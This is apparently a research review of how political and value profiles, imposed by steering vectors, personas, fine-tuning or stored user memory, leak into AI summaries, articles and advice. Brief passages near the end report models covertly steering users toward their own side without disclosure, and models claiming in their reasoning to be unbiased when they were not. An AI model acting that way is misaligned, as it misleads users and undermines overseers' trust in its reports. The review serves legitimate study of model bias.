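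The best direction for classifying text may not be the best one for steering. The difference between the average Republican and Democratic activations separated Tam's tweets less well than the trained probe did, at about 72% compared with 94%. Gurgurov and colleagues still steered with this kind of difference, citing earlier work that had found it more effective than probe weights. Even a well-chosen direction can fail on some prompts. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) notes in a review of earlier work that the same vector can steer some inputs as intended but have a weak or reversed effect on others.

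### Slant or damage

Strong steering can make text incoherent. Kim and colleagues found that fewer than 40% of essays were coherent at steering strengths beyond 30 in either direction. At −50, an essay on abortion kept repeating "or are not able to work". Because steering is applied at every token, small errors can build up over a long text.

The rewriting result is hard to interpret because Zhang tested rewriting only at strengths of ±30, but limited the voting task to ±20 because ±30 often produced incoherent answers. Weaker steering might have produced smaller shifts in more readable text, or might have left the rewrites neutral. If the model usually writes with a liberal lean, steering it right would take it further from the text it was trained to produce, which could explain why right-steering did more damage.

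Weak steering can slant a text while leaving it coherent. When Hu and colleagues steered Mistral-7B slightly to the right on inherited wealth, it defended inheritance but still mentioned concerns. The later layers sometimes appeared to undo the steering. On a question about taxing the rich, right-wing steering made "negative" the most likely next word in the middle layers, but in the last two layers the most likely was "subject", which could be the start of "subjective" in a refusal to take sides.

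Questionnaires can hide the damage because a model only has to produce one valid option per item. Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B with a direction learned from English text. In English, the steered model averaged at most 1.4 unusable answers on the 62-item Political Compass Test. In Turkish, steering in the liberal direction at a strength of 25 raised the average from 0.6 to 32.8, more than half the test. From the English results alone, steering would seem to have worked without side effects.

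A model judge can mistake damage for slant, for example when a broken text contains a few partisan phrases. Researchers can check for this by adding a random vector to the model's activations, of the same size as the political one. If the random vector breaks as many texts but doesn't shift them consistently to one side, the slant comes from the political vector's direction and the damage from its size.

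## Summaries and the choice of facts

A summary can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A political profile could affect which facts a model keeps, whose claims it reports, what it puts first and how it words the result. Models make these kinds of mistakes even without steering. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, hand-checked 880 sentences from news summaries written by web browsers' AI features. The source articles didn't fully support 163 of the sentences, and 51 of those credited a claim or an action to the wrong person or group. Typically, "A said X" and "B said Y" became "A and B said X and Y".

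The order of facts can also change the impression a summary gives. One article in the same study opened with the news that a fire was under control, then described its start. The summaries put the events in chronological order, so they opened with the fire breaking out. A model judge detected fear in the summaries but not in the article.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) gives an example of how wording can differ between two summaries of an article on a study of meat in South Africa. The human-written summary reports that the study found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages. A model's summary says the country has been "hit by a growing scandal". Both may be accurate, but the model's version adds a judgment.

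### Three facts out of six

Suppose a news report about a city's minimum-wage rise contains six facts, three that supporters would cite and three that opponents would cite. Two models, one steered to the left and another steered to the right, each summarise the report in three facts.

| Fact in the report | Cited by | Left-steered summary | Right-steered summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rose for 9,000 workers | Supporters | Kept | Dropped |
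| Fewer workers quit their jobs | Supporters | Kept | Dropped |
| Fewer families applied for food aid | Supporters | Dropped | Dropped |
| Some restaurants cut hours | Opponents | Kept | Kept |
| Menu prices rose by 4% | Opponents | Dropped | Kept |
| Two cafés closed | Opponents | Dropped | Kept |

A simple measure of omission compares how much of each side's material survives:

**coverage gap = share of supporters' facts kept − share of opponents' facts kept**

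The left-steered summary keeps 67% of the supporters' facts and 33% of the opponents', a gap of +33 points. The right-steered summary keeps none of the supporters' facts and all of the opponents', a gap of −100 points.

The left-steered summary is as even as it could be, because three facts can't split equally between two sides. So a gap of 33 points in one summary is no evidence of slant, though the same gap averaged over hundreds of articles would be. If the unsteered model also keeps two of the supporters' facts and one of the opponents', the left-wing profile has changed nothing, while the right-wing profile has moved the gap by −133 points.

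The count treats every fact as equally important, which is debatable when one concerns 9,000 people and another concerns two cafés. The person scoring the summaries also has to decide which side each fact helps. They can get both judgments wrong, but at least the judgments are visible.

The usual quality scores for summaries are poor at detecting misrepresented or missing opinions. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) show this in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* with a toy debate in which John wants to spend money on doughnuts, Paul calls that a waste, and Ringo prefers pastries. On BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, a faithful summary scored 0.79, one that swapped John's and Paul's opinions scored 0.72, and one that left Ringo out scored 0.71. Both flawed summaries scored higher than an accurate paraphrase, which scored 0.62.

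Their alternative scores each speaker separately. A second model reads only the summary and reconstructs what each person said, and the researchers compare the reconstruction with the original speech. Missing content counts as omission, and content the speaker never expressed counts as misrepresentation. With this method, the summary with swapped opinions fell to 0.50, against 0.77 for the faithful one. The accurate paraphrase scored 0.56, so the method still penalises rewording heavily.

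### Who an encyclopedia article is about

The direct test of stance leakage would be to give a model a political profile, ask it for a plain summary of a news report, and record which facts it keeps. A brief search found no study that does this. Zhang's steered rewrites come close to this test, since the prompt asked for neutral text, but a rewrite is supposed to keep everything, so the model doesn't have to choose which facts to include.

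In *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026), GPT-5-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3 wrote encyclopedia articles from memory, so they had to choose which facts to include. The subjects were related to the US civil rights movement, Dutch colonisation in Southeast Asia, and ancient Babylon. For about 27,000 articles, the system prompt included one of three personas. The left-leaning persona emphasised structural inequality and marginalised perspectives, the conservative one emphasised institutional continuity, traditional values and social order, and the "scientific-neutral" one avoided advocacy.

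The prompt for the articles also asked for "professional, neutral paragraphs under every heading". A model with a partisan persona therefore had conflicting instructions, so any slant in its articles falls somewhere between requested slant and leakage.

The personas changed how often the articles mentioned particular people and groups. In the civil rights articles, the left-leaning persona mentioned Malcolm X, Bayard Rustin, Fannie Lou Hamer, the Black Panthers, and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee, a protest group led by young activists, more often than the other personas did. The conservative persona did the same for Lincoln, Kennedy, Johnson and Congress. The gap between the personas that mentioned Malcolm X most and least was 1.42 mentions per 1,000 words. For Lincoln, it was 1.61. The articles averaged about 830 to 1,000 words, so these gaps amount to one or two extra mentions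 per article.

For section headings, the researchers measured overlap between articles on the same subject under different personas:

**overlap = headings found in both articles ÷ all the different headings in the two articles**

Two articles with six headings each and one in common would score 1/11, or 0.09. GPT-5-mini's articles averaged 0.02 to 0.06, depending on the topic and the pair of personas, so it appears to have reorganised the whole article for each persona. Llama's averaged 0.77 to 0.98, because it kept nearly the same outline under every persona. It did change the prose, and few three-word phrases matched.

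Some of that difference may come from wording rather than politics, since "Early life" and "Early years" count as different headings and GPT-5-mini may word its headings differently each time. Comparing two articles written under the same persona would show how much of the low overlap comes from the persona.

Accuracy barely changed between personas. For the same model and topic, the share of correct claims, among those the researchers could confirm or refute, differed by at most 3.6 percentage points between any two personas. Fact-checking these articles claim by claim wouldn't reveal which persona had written them. Saeed and Razniewski acknowledge that their accuracy measure doesn't account for what an article leaves out, and that an accurate article can still be unbalanced.

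The study measured vocabulary with fixed word lists instead of a model judge, which makes the results easy to check. Articles about Dutch colonisation contained 3.5 critical words per 1,000, such as "exploitation" and "plunder", under the left-leaning persona and 2.1 under the conservative one. But the conservative list for civil rights includes "king", "reverend" and "nonviolence", so an article about Martin Luther King would look conservative whatever it argued.

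The personas had less effect on subjects further from politics. The researchers repeated the test with two of the models on quantum physics and *One Piece*, a Japanese comic about pirates. They found six statistically significant differences across four combinations of model and topic, compared with 37 across nine combinations for the main topics. But five of the six were in *One Piece*, where GPT-5-mini used 10.3 more words per 1,000 from a general list of progressive words under the left-leaning persona than under the neutral one. The story pits freedom against tyranny, so it has political themes that a persona can emphasize.

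A model summarising a source has less freedom than one writing from memory, because the source limits what it can mention. Steering could therefore affect summaries less, especially summaries of short reports. A long report with dozens of names and claims still gives the model many facts to choose from.

### Summaries written for one side

In *When Neutral Summaries Are Not That Neutral*, Vijay, Priyanshu and KhudaBukhsh (2024) collected 20,344 news articles on abortion, guns, healthcare, immigration and LGBTQ+ rights. They asked four models to summarise each article from a pro-Democratic viewpoint, from a pro-Republican viewpoint, and with no viewpoint specified. Because they asked for the slant in the partisan versions, those versions don't show whether the models would slant a plain summary.

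The partisan summaries contained familiar talking points. On immigration, words such as "comprehensive" and "reform" were more common in the Democratic summaries, and "security" and "fence" in the Republican ones. On healthcare, the contrast was between access and cost. Both sides of each contrast could come from the same article, so a model can favor either party by including some facts and leaving out others.

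To find out which version the default summaries resembled more, the researchers trained classifiers to distinguish default summaries from partisan ones. They then subtracted one accuracy from the other:

**index = accuracy at telling Democratic from default − accuracy at telling Republican from default**

A negative index means the default is harder to distinguish from the Democratic version. The average was −2.83 percentage points. PaLM 2, a Google model, had the largest gap, −9.49 points on guns. Vicuna's average was very close to zero.

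These gaps are small, and so were the differences between the versions. On average, the classifiers were right about 55% of the time for Democratic summaries and 58% for Republican ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Either the models slanted their summaries only slightly when told to, or the classifiers missed much of the slant. All four models date from 2023, and current models would probably follow the instruction more fully.

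The index also doesn't compare the summaries with the articles. If the articles leaned left, a faithful default summary would too. The same result could arise if the Republican instruction changed the models' usual wording more than the Democratic one did.

### Steering vectors and a plain request

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, tested activation steering on summaries, but they did not steer political views. They asked 13 open-weight models to summarize chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. The basic prompt specified only the number of sentences. While the models wrote, the researchers added a steering vector for one of four properties: focus on a topic, positive sentiment, simple language or toxicity. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of contrasting texts.

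The table gives the results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. A strength of 0 is the unsteered model.

| Property | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus on the chosen topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Sentiment (0 is neutral) | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Reading difficulty | 6.69 | 6.52 | 6.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

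The topic scores are the most relevant result for the choice of facts. At a steering strength of −2, the chosen topic almost disappeared from the summaries, although the articles and the request were the same. The study did not test political vectors this way, but if a vector can suppress a topic, a political vector could plausibly suppress one side's concerns, such as the cuts to workers' hours in the minimum-wage report.

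At steering strengths beyond 2 in either direction, models began to invent facts in their summaries that matched the direction of steering. With positive steering, they sometimes added good news that was not in the article, much as politically steered models have invented quotations. At still higher strengths, they repeated words associated with the vector. Larger models could be steered more strongly before these problems appeared. Models were more likely to invent facts when steered for sentiment than for readability.

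Moderate steering is harder to detect. In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, sentiment shifted steadily with the strength of the steering vector, but similarity to human-written reference summaries did not drop noticeably at strengths between about −1.5 and 1.5. A developer who monitored only that similarity would miss the shift in sentiment.

Prompts that asked for a property, such as an optimistic tone, did less damage than vectors. They had less effect than vectors in small models and about as much in large ones. Combining a prompt with a vector gave the strongest control.

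It isn't clear whether a political vector would behave like the sentiment vector or the toxicity one. Toxicity hardly appeared until the steering was strong enough to badly degrade the text, probably because the models' safety training had trained them to avoid it. If a model has also been trained to avoid partisan summaries, moderate political steering might have little effect.

### What summarisers do without a profile

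The baseline for leakage is the model's unsteered summaries, which already differ from their sources in politically relevant ways. In *P3SUM*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a classifier to label articles and their summaries as left, centre or right. The two labels differed in more than half of cases for the summarisers of the time, including GPT-3.5. Human-written summaries did no better, with labels that differed from the article's in 57% of cases in a collection from CNN and the Daily Mail and 61% in one from the BBC.

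The BBC figures also cast doubt on the classifier. In 38% of cases, it labelled the article left and its human-written summary right, while it did the reverse in only 5%. BBC journalists are unlikely to have reversed the politics of so many stories in one direction, and a single sentence is probably too little text to classify reliably.

Pastorino and Moosavi also used BBC articles, but asked whether a summary had a frame at all. They counted a summary as framed if it presented events through an identifiable interpretation, for example by assigning blame or emphasising one aspect. Three OpenAI models voted on 15,499 summaries from 27 systems. The researchers then corrected the votes using 320 summaries that experts had labelled:

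**framing rate = 0.778 × share voted framed + 0.163 × share voted unframed**

Each group's weight is the share of it that the experts considered framed. On political news, human-written summaries had a framing rate of about 53%, and nearly all the more capable models, such as GPT-4 and Claude, exceeded it. On health and science, the human rate was 31%, and many of the larger models exceeded that too. Models fine-tuned on the BBC summaries framed less than their base versions, so training examples can change how much a model frames.

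The label doesn't record political direction, so it is of limited use for testing steering. A model's summaries could all switch from blaming employers to blaming regulators without changing its framing rate.

Cunningham and colleagues had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates from 2005 and 2006, containing 1,242 speeches. Left-of-centre speakers fared better in the summaries from the two Claude models, Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, mainly because the summaries included more of what they had said. The researchers controlled for when people spoke but not for what they said, so some of the gap could come from the speeches themselves, for example if left-wing speakers made more concrete proposals.

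Speaking order mattered more. Regression estimates for Sonnet 4 imply a score of about 0.46 for the first speaker and 0.17 for someone halfway through the debate. Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change this, but summarising each speech separately and then combining the results reduced the effect. With Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, this method also revealed a left-of-centre advantage, previously hidden because the model had left out so many speakers of every party.

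The browser audit was more reassuring. In February and March 2026, Xia and colleagues collected summaries that Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity Comet generated for political news articles, 13,777 in all. GPT-5.2 rated the slant of each article and each summary on a five-point scale. On average across the browsers, 28% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones received summaries less slanted than the originals. Of the articles rated neutral, 94.7% received neutral summaries.

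On average, a browser reduced the slant of about 1,650 articles and added slant to about 440. Roughly 70% of slanted articles kept their slant. GPT-5.2 matched a human rater on slant only 80% of the time, so some of these changes are probably rating errors. But random errors alone would produce about as many increases as reductions, and there were nearly four times as many reductions.

The averages hide some political asymmetry. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet showed no such gap. All three browsers neutralised articles favourable to Republicans more often than articles critical of them (41% compared with 23% on average). After reading a sample, the researchers suggested that this second gap may be partly innocent, because praise often depends on selective emphasis, which a summary easily loses, whereas criticism is often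 the article's subject and has to stay.

The direction of the slant also varied by topic. Summaries of neutral articles about gender and diversity leaned left in 14% of cases and right in 3%. On Israel and the Middle East, summaries toned down left-leaning articles more often than right-leaning ones. A conservative profile that had the same effect on every topic could therefore make summaries about gender and diversity more balanced and those about Israel and the Middle East less balanced.

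### Calmer wording, uneven coverage

Summarisers can reduce slant, frame the news more often than people do, and cover the left more fully. These findings are compatible because each study makes a different comparison. Xia and colleagues compare a summary with its article, which might be an angry opinion column. Pastorino and Moosavi use a BBC journalist's one-sentence version of a news story as their standard. A summary can be much calmer than the column and still more interpretive than the journalist's sentence. The parliamentary study compares the coverage of different speakers, which can be unequal in a text with an even tone.

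Suppose a column in favour of the minimum-wage rise calls its opponents greedy, gives four facts that support the rise and concedes two that don't. A model's summary drops the insult, keeps three of the supporting facts and leaves out both concessions. A judge would probably rate the summary as less slanted than the column because the loaded language is gone. But the coverage gap is +75 points, and a reader of the summary wouldn't learn that the columnist had conceded anything.

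GPT-5.2 would have trouble detecting this because it rated each text on its own. Its instructions mentioned missing perspectives, but it couldn't compare a summary with the original article. In one of the audit's examples, an article spent 20 paragraphs on a proposal to pay Americans dividends from government savings, with detailed calculations and quotations from both sides. The summaries opened by stating that the payments were almost certainly not going to happen. Xia and colleagues found that when summaries were more negative than their articles, the models had mostly kept the criticism and dropped the context that softened it.

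The studies also tested different systems. The browsers are finished products, and their makers may have instructed them to write neutrally. Edge sometimes introduces its output as a "neutral summary", more often for articles favourable to Republicans (6.6%) than to Democrats (1.9%). The parliamentary study used models outside a browser, and the framing study used mostly older models.

A steered model's habit of writing calmly might keep the adjectives out of a summary while its profile still influenced which facts went in. A test that scored only tone would then find little or no carry-over. Counting the facts kept from each side, with and without the profile, would reveal the difference. Researchers should also test each article with its facts in several different orders. If the opponents' case usually comes in the middle, a model that neglects the middle of articles will leave it out whatever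 its profile.

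## Advice, moral verdicts and recommendations

A profile has more ways to affect a model's advice than its summaries. A model giving advice has to weigh the facts and usually recommends something, whereas one summarising a report can leave the conclusion to the reader.

Suppose the café owner again asks what to pay a new barista. A profile could affect which options the model offers, such as whether it mentions a raise after three months or only compares starting wages. It could affect which consequences the model mentions, for example the payroll cost but not the cost of replacing someone who quits. It could also change the recommendation itself, or only how firmly the model states it, as in "pay the minimum" rather than "the minimum is probably fine for now".

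A recommendation can also stay the same while the weighing behind it shifts. Suppose a model scored each wage like this:

**score = weight on cost × rating for cost + weight on staff × rating for staff**

The legal minimum wage scores 9 out of 10 for cost and 2 for staff, and a wage $3 higher scores 5 and 8. With equal weights of 0.5, the higher wage leads 6.5 to 5.5. If steering raises the weight on cost to 0.55 and lowers the weight on staff to 0.45, the higher wage still leads, 6.35 to 5.85. At weights of 0.65 and 0.35, the legal minimum leads 6.55 to 6.05.

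Language models probably don't calculate anything this tidy. But as with questionnaire answers, a test that records only the final choice would miss the first shift and overstate the second. The model's probabilities for each possible answer measure these shifts more finely.

### From survey ratings to verdicts on Reddit

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) used probabilities in this way to test whether training a model on survey answers changes its moral verdicts. They combined 594 sentences, each expressing one of the ten Schwartz values, with differently worded survey questions to make 16,000 examples in which the model rates a statement from 1 to 6.

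The researchers fine-tuned copies of three small open models, Falcon3 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For each of ten values, they trained one copy of each model to rate every sentence about that value 1 and to keep its usual ratings for the other nine. They also trained a control copy of each model on its usual ratings for all ten values. Comparing the other copies with the control separates the effect of the changed ratings from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

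The training worked on the survey. On sentences the models had not seen, ratings for the target value fell by an average of 2.26 points in Falcon, 2.39 in Llama and 2.57 in Qwen. Ratings for the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points.

The verdicts concerned posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and predicted the verdicts of someone who cares a lot about that value and someone who cares little about it. Two people checked 290 posts and rated the labels and predictions mostly reasonable, with averages of 4.1 out of 5 for the values and 4.4 for the predicted verdicts.

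In one post, someone who has recently got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. The value at stake is security. A person who puts security first would probably find the refusal reasonable, while a person who cares little about it would think the friend's need should come first. Training a model to rate security low should therefore make "at fault" a more likely verdict. For this post, Nie and colleagues' measure is:

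**gain = change in P(at fault) − change in P(not at fault) + 0.5 × change in P(neutral)**

In an invented case, the control model gives "at fault" a probability of 30%, "not at fault" 60% and "neutral" 10%. The model trained to rate security low gives them 38%, 50% and 12%. The gain is the sum of the changes, ignoring their signs: 8 + 10 + 2, or 20%. Yet both models still give "not at fault" the highest probability. The largest possible gain is 200%, when all the probability moves from one verdict to another. A gain of 20% therefore doesn't mean that 20% of the verdicts changed.

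The table shows the average gain for each value with enough posts to test.

| Value trained down | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 12.5% | 25.6% | 8.7% |
| Achievement | 13.7% | 19.2% | 39.6% |
| Power | −0.9% | 7.4% | 5.4% |
| Security | 10.6% | 12.4% | 60.7% |
| Conformity | −3.6% | −2.4% | −3.0% |
| Benevolence | 3.5% | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Universalism | 3.6% | 8.2% | 14.6% |
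| Weighted average | 5.1% | 10.6% | 18.5% |

Five of the seven values carried over to the verdicts in all three models. Qwen's high average comes mostly from one value, security. If security is excluded for both models, Qwen's average is about 9.5%, slightly below Llama's.

The size of the change in survey ratings was a poor predictor of the change in verdicts. In Qwen, ratings fell by similar amounts for security (2.99 points) and conformity (3.13 points), but on verdicts security had the largest gain in the study and conformity had none.

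Training models in the other direction, to give a value the top rating of 6, had weaker effects. Verdicts moved the intended way by an average of 3.6% in Llama, 2.1% in Qwen and 0.6% in Falcon. Most ratings were already high, so there was little room to raise them. The weaker effect matters because users are more likely to want an assistant that puts more weight on the values they care about than one that ignores a value.

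### Why conformity failed

Nie and colleagues traced the failure to the wording of the training sentences. About 75% of the conformity sentences contained words such as "follow", "obey" or "rules", and only 20% contained words such as "choose", "pursue" or "improve". The pattern was reversed for values other than conformity and its neighbours on Schwartz's circle, security and tradition. A sentence about sticking to a volunteer organisation's protocols, for example, describes restraint. A low rating for that sentence teaches the model what not to care about, but perhaps little about how somebody with that attitude would judge a family quarrel.

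To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity sentences as things a person actively does, then repeated the training. The gains rose from −3.6% to 3.6% in Falcon, from −2.4% to 2.8% in Llama and from −3.0% to 2.0% in Qwen. They also rewrote sentences about self-direction, benevolence and universalism to sound more like restraint or maintaining a fixed state. This reduced the gain for every value in every model. For example, the gain for universalism in Qwen fell from 14.6% to −11.8%.

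Results in both directions are good evidence that wording matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Nearly half of the security and tradition sentences combined also used the vocabulary of restraint, yet security still carried over in all three models. Some rewrites may also have changed more than the wording. One turned a sentence about setting one's own goals in education into a sentence about the importance of clear personal goals. The new version says less about choosing for oneself, which is the core of self-direction.

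Even after the rewrite, conformity gained less than most other values. Still, anyone who writes training data can easily apply the practical lesson, which is to describe what a person with the value does and to check the effect on something other than the survey.

### Other methods and other tasks

The same sentences had almost no effect on verdicts when the researchers used them for preference training or activation steering. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. Here the better answer opposed the target value and the worse one endorsed it. The average gains were 1.1% in Falcon, −3.6% in Llama and 0.3% in Qwen. Activation steering with vectors from the same pairs produced average gains between −0.8% and 1.2%.

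For activation steering, Nie and colleagues picked the layer with the largest effect on survey answers. That layer may have been the wrong one for moral verdicts, and a vector from another layer, or from material closer to the posts, could do better.

The survey-trained models also played MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which the player picks numbered actions to score points. The games record harmful acts and attempts to gain power as well. Models trained to rate achievement low scored fewer points in all three cases, and committed fewer violations. The lower scores fit the value they were trained on, because the prompt told them to complete as many achievements as possible.

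Training models to value power less had mixed effects on measured power-seeking, which rose in Llama, fell in Falcon and didn't change in Qwen. Game scores also fell in Llama and Falcon, so lower scores aren't specific to training models to value achievement less. Nie and colleagues point out that the survey sentences describe legitimate authority, wealth and recognition, while the games count harmful power-seeking.

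The study's main limit is that no model wrote advice about the Reddit posts. Instead, the researchers calculated the probabilities of three fixed labels. A written reply about the loan could call the refusal fair and then suggest lending a smaller amount or helping the friend make a budget. The labels are also verdicts on something the person has already done, whereas people who ask for advice usually still have a choice to make.

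### One value above all others

Written replies to dilemmas are closer to advice. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one that studied shared neurons) uses 36 scenarios built around 12 pairs of opposed Schwartz values. In one scenario, which sets security against self-direction, a government wants to monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. GPT-4o filled in the details to make 1,440 questions, and later scored on a six-point scale how strongly each reply expressed each value.

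Ten models each gave a neutral answer, an answer in a role that favoured a value, and an answer in a role that opposed it. For surveillance, the roles might be a security official and a civil-rights activist. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the model expressed the value most in the favourable role, less in the neutral answer, and least in the opposing role. The gap between the two roles averaged 2.46 points and was largest for power (3.20) and smallest for security (1.58).

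The researchers also instructed GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to act as someone "strictly governed by a single supreme principle", followed by one of the ten values. The named value ranked first in the replies in all 20 cases, including two where it had already ranked first without the instruction. Power rose from ninth place in GPT-5.2 and from last place in Qwen3-Max. Conformity, which had not carried over from survey training into verdicts, rose from fifth and seventh respectively.

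This is requested slant, since the prompt openly asks for one value to decide everything. Real value profiles are also less extreme. A person may rank benevolence first, security second and achievement fifth, and her assistant should apply the lower-ranked values when benevolence isn't at stake. A prompt that names a single supreme value can't test whether a model does this.

Zhang and colleagues found that the ten models wrote slightly negative assessments of power and conformity on average, even when asked to evaluate them favourably. A model may therefore choose the option that fits a value without describing that value favourably. The study also found that when the prompt demanded an immediate, binding choice, all ten models gave security higher priority and hedonism lower priority. Tests of steered advice need to keep the urgency of the requests constant, or researchers could mistake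 the effect of a deadline for the effect of a profile.

### Whose opinion the advice follows

Advice that agrees with the user may come from the model's profile or from mirroring. In *Advising or Convincing?*, Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking each question twice with opposite leanings.

They first made six models choose a side on 220 questions without a correct answer, from student debt to whether a small team should review all its code. Each model then answered a user who leaned toward that side and a user who leaned against it, both of whom asked for help in thinking it through. Two model judges scored the replies from −4 to +4, where positive scores favour the side the model had chosen:

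**model's influence = (score for the agreeing user + score for the disagreeing user) ÷ 2**

**user's influence = (score for the agreeing user − score for the disagreeing user) ÷ 2**

Suppose a model would itself choose to pay the legal minimum wage. Its advice scores +3 when the owner leans toward the minimum and +1 when she leans toward a higher wage. The model's influence is then 2 and the user's is 1. If the scores were +3 and −3 instead, the model's influence would be 0 and the user's 3, so each owner would get advice that matched her own view.

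The models behaved very differently on 50 public policy questions. These results are for a version in which someone else has asked the user the question.

| Model | Model's influence | User's influence | Replies without a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.6 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 3% |
| Ministral 14B | 0.30 | 3.04 | 25% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.25 | 2.84 | 13% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.19 | 2.75 | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31 | 0.67 | 89% |
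| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.04 | 0.64 | 88% |

All six models could argue either side almost perfectly when told which one to take, so ability doesn't explain these differences. When the user faced the decision personally, the user's influence fell by about half a point on average across the five subject areas, while the model's stayed about the same. The models' own views also had more than four times as much influence on moral dilemmas as on public policy.

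None of these models had an assigned profile, but the results suggest how one might affect their advice. A profile that changes which side Grok picks would probably change its policy advice too. The same profile could have little effect on Ministral, because its advice mostly follows the user. Claude Sonnet 5 might still decline to give a verdict. A developer would have to measure the effect separately for political and moral questions, because the results differ so much between the two.

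The model's influence can be hard to notice. It was easy to see when Grok opened with "No" whether the user was for or against cancelling student debt. But when users asked about the etiquette of asking a friend how much rent they pay, Claude Sonnet 5 offered to test each user's view "rather than just confirm it", then moved both toward its own side. Across the six models, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time when the model had chosen the other side, and 16% of the time when it had chosen the same one. Only 15% of critical replies disclosed that the model had its own view. The share was 42% for Claude Sonnet 5 and zero for Muse.

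*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with practical questions whose answers are hard to check. The values that affected the models' answers included a preference for morally good outcomes and for the company that made them. A biased estimate can slant a user's decision even if the model recommends nothing. On rough numerical estimates, Claude models wrote in their reasoning that they were unbiased when they weren't, while Qwen models explained how their values had changed the answer.

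### Reversing the advice from inside the model

Activation steering changed written replies in Pradhan and colleagues' experiments. For each of the three open models, they calculated the difference between its average activations when it agreed with the side in the request and when it disagreed. They then used this difference to steer the model against its own choice.

The steering vector moved Qwen's replies from +1.29, in favour of its own side, to −1.76, against it. Ministral's replies also reversed, while Muse's barely moved. A random vector of the same size didn't reverse the replies, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the change. About half of Ministral's replies were garbled at full strength, but at half strength 96% were usable and moved in the same direction. The steering vector had almost no effect when the prompt asked the model to argue for a stated side.

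This result differs from the near-zero steering results for the Reddit verdicts, but the vectors were also quite different. Nie and colleagues took theirs from survey sentences about one value. Pradhan and colleagues took theirs from the activations of models that were considering the kind of request the researchers later tested. Their vector also represents agreement with whichever side the model is shown, rather than a political or moral profile. The experiment shows that changing activations can reverse advice, but a developer can't conclude from it whether a vector for economic conservatism would change the café owner's advice about wages.

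A brief search found no 2026 study that gave a model a political or value profile and then measured its advice on money, health, careers or voting. Tam's two lists of cities to move to are similar evidence, but two lists are too few to support a conclusion.

### ChatGPT with a user's views on file

Commercial assistants can carry a user's opinions from one conversation to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) presented ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, with a user who held typically Republican or typically Democratic opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They never named a party. The opinions were either in the custom instructions, a text box whose contents apply to every conversation, or in ChatGPT's memory, where it had stored them after earlier chats. They used three new accounts and asked eight questions, each in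 a fresh chat.

The recommendations differed most when the question was broad. When asked for three ways to improve America, ChatGPT told the Republican user with custom instructions to secure the border, support local school choice and make government more accountable, including through term limits. The Democratic user's list was education funding, electoral reform and clean energy. When asked how to improve the world, ChatGPT suggested church programmes and border enforcement to the Republican user, although neither religion nor immigration was among the four opinions on file.

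Other answers differed mainly in emphasis. All of them described voter registration as necessary, but only those for the Republican user didn't mention problems with the current system. Answers on the effects of climate change were much the same for everyone, and the researchers saw no link between the user's politics and the news topics ChatGPT chose.

The study is too small to show how often any of this happens. Most questions have one answer for each version of the user, and the same user might have received a different list on another day. GPT-4o is also an old model. The researchers measured how many distinct words two answers shared. Answers to the two Republican versions had an average overlap of 0.23, about the same as the overlap between Republican and Democratic answers (0.24 to 0.25). Answers to the two Democratic versions overlapped by 0.30. By this measure, the Republican answers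 are no more like each other than like the Democratic ones, although the recommendations look partisan to a reader.

Getting the opinions into memory was harder than typing them into a box. ChatGPT kept arguing against the Republican user's objections to diversity programmes, and stored the opinion only after about 20 messages and a direct order to remember it. If that was typical, the memory feature would have built a fuller profile of some users than of others.

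The profile here describes the user, so the model is mirroring the user when its advice changes. User biographies caused similar shifts in multiple-choice answers, but here the shifts appear in open recommendations. More information about the user may not increase the effect proportionally. Fu and colleagues found that when users revealed both an identity and an opinion, the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the two separate effects.

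### Whether readers change their minds

Slanted advice matters more if it changes what people think. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested whether it does by asking 1,523 Americans to choose "support" or "oppose" for proposals on gun control, immigration, police and taxes. For each proposal, participants answered either after chatting with a model for three minutes or without chatting first.

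The researchers gave the same models either a hidden instruction to argue for one side or an instruction only to stay on topic. They had chosen models whose survey answers on that subject were among the most conservative or most liberal, so even the unsteered models leaned to one side in the survey.

The steered conversations moved participants toward the model's side by 10.6 percentage points more than the unsteered ones did. Steering worked in both political directions. The unsteered conversations had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the experiment was large enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. A model told to present both sides also made no detectable difference compared with no conversation.

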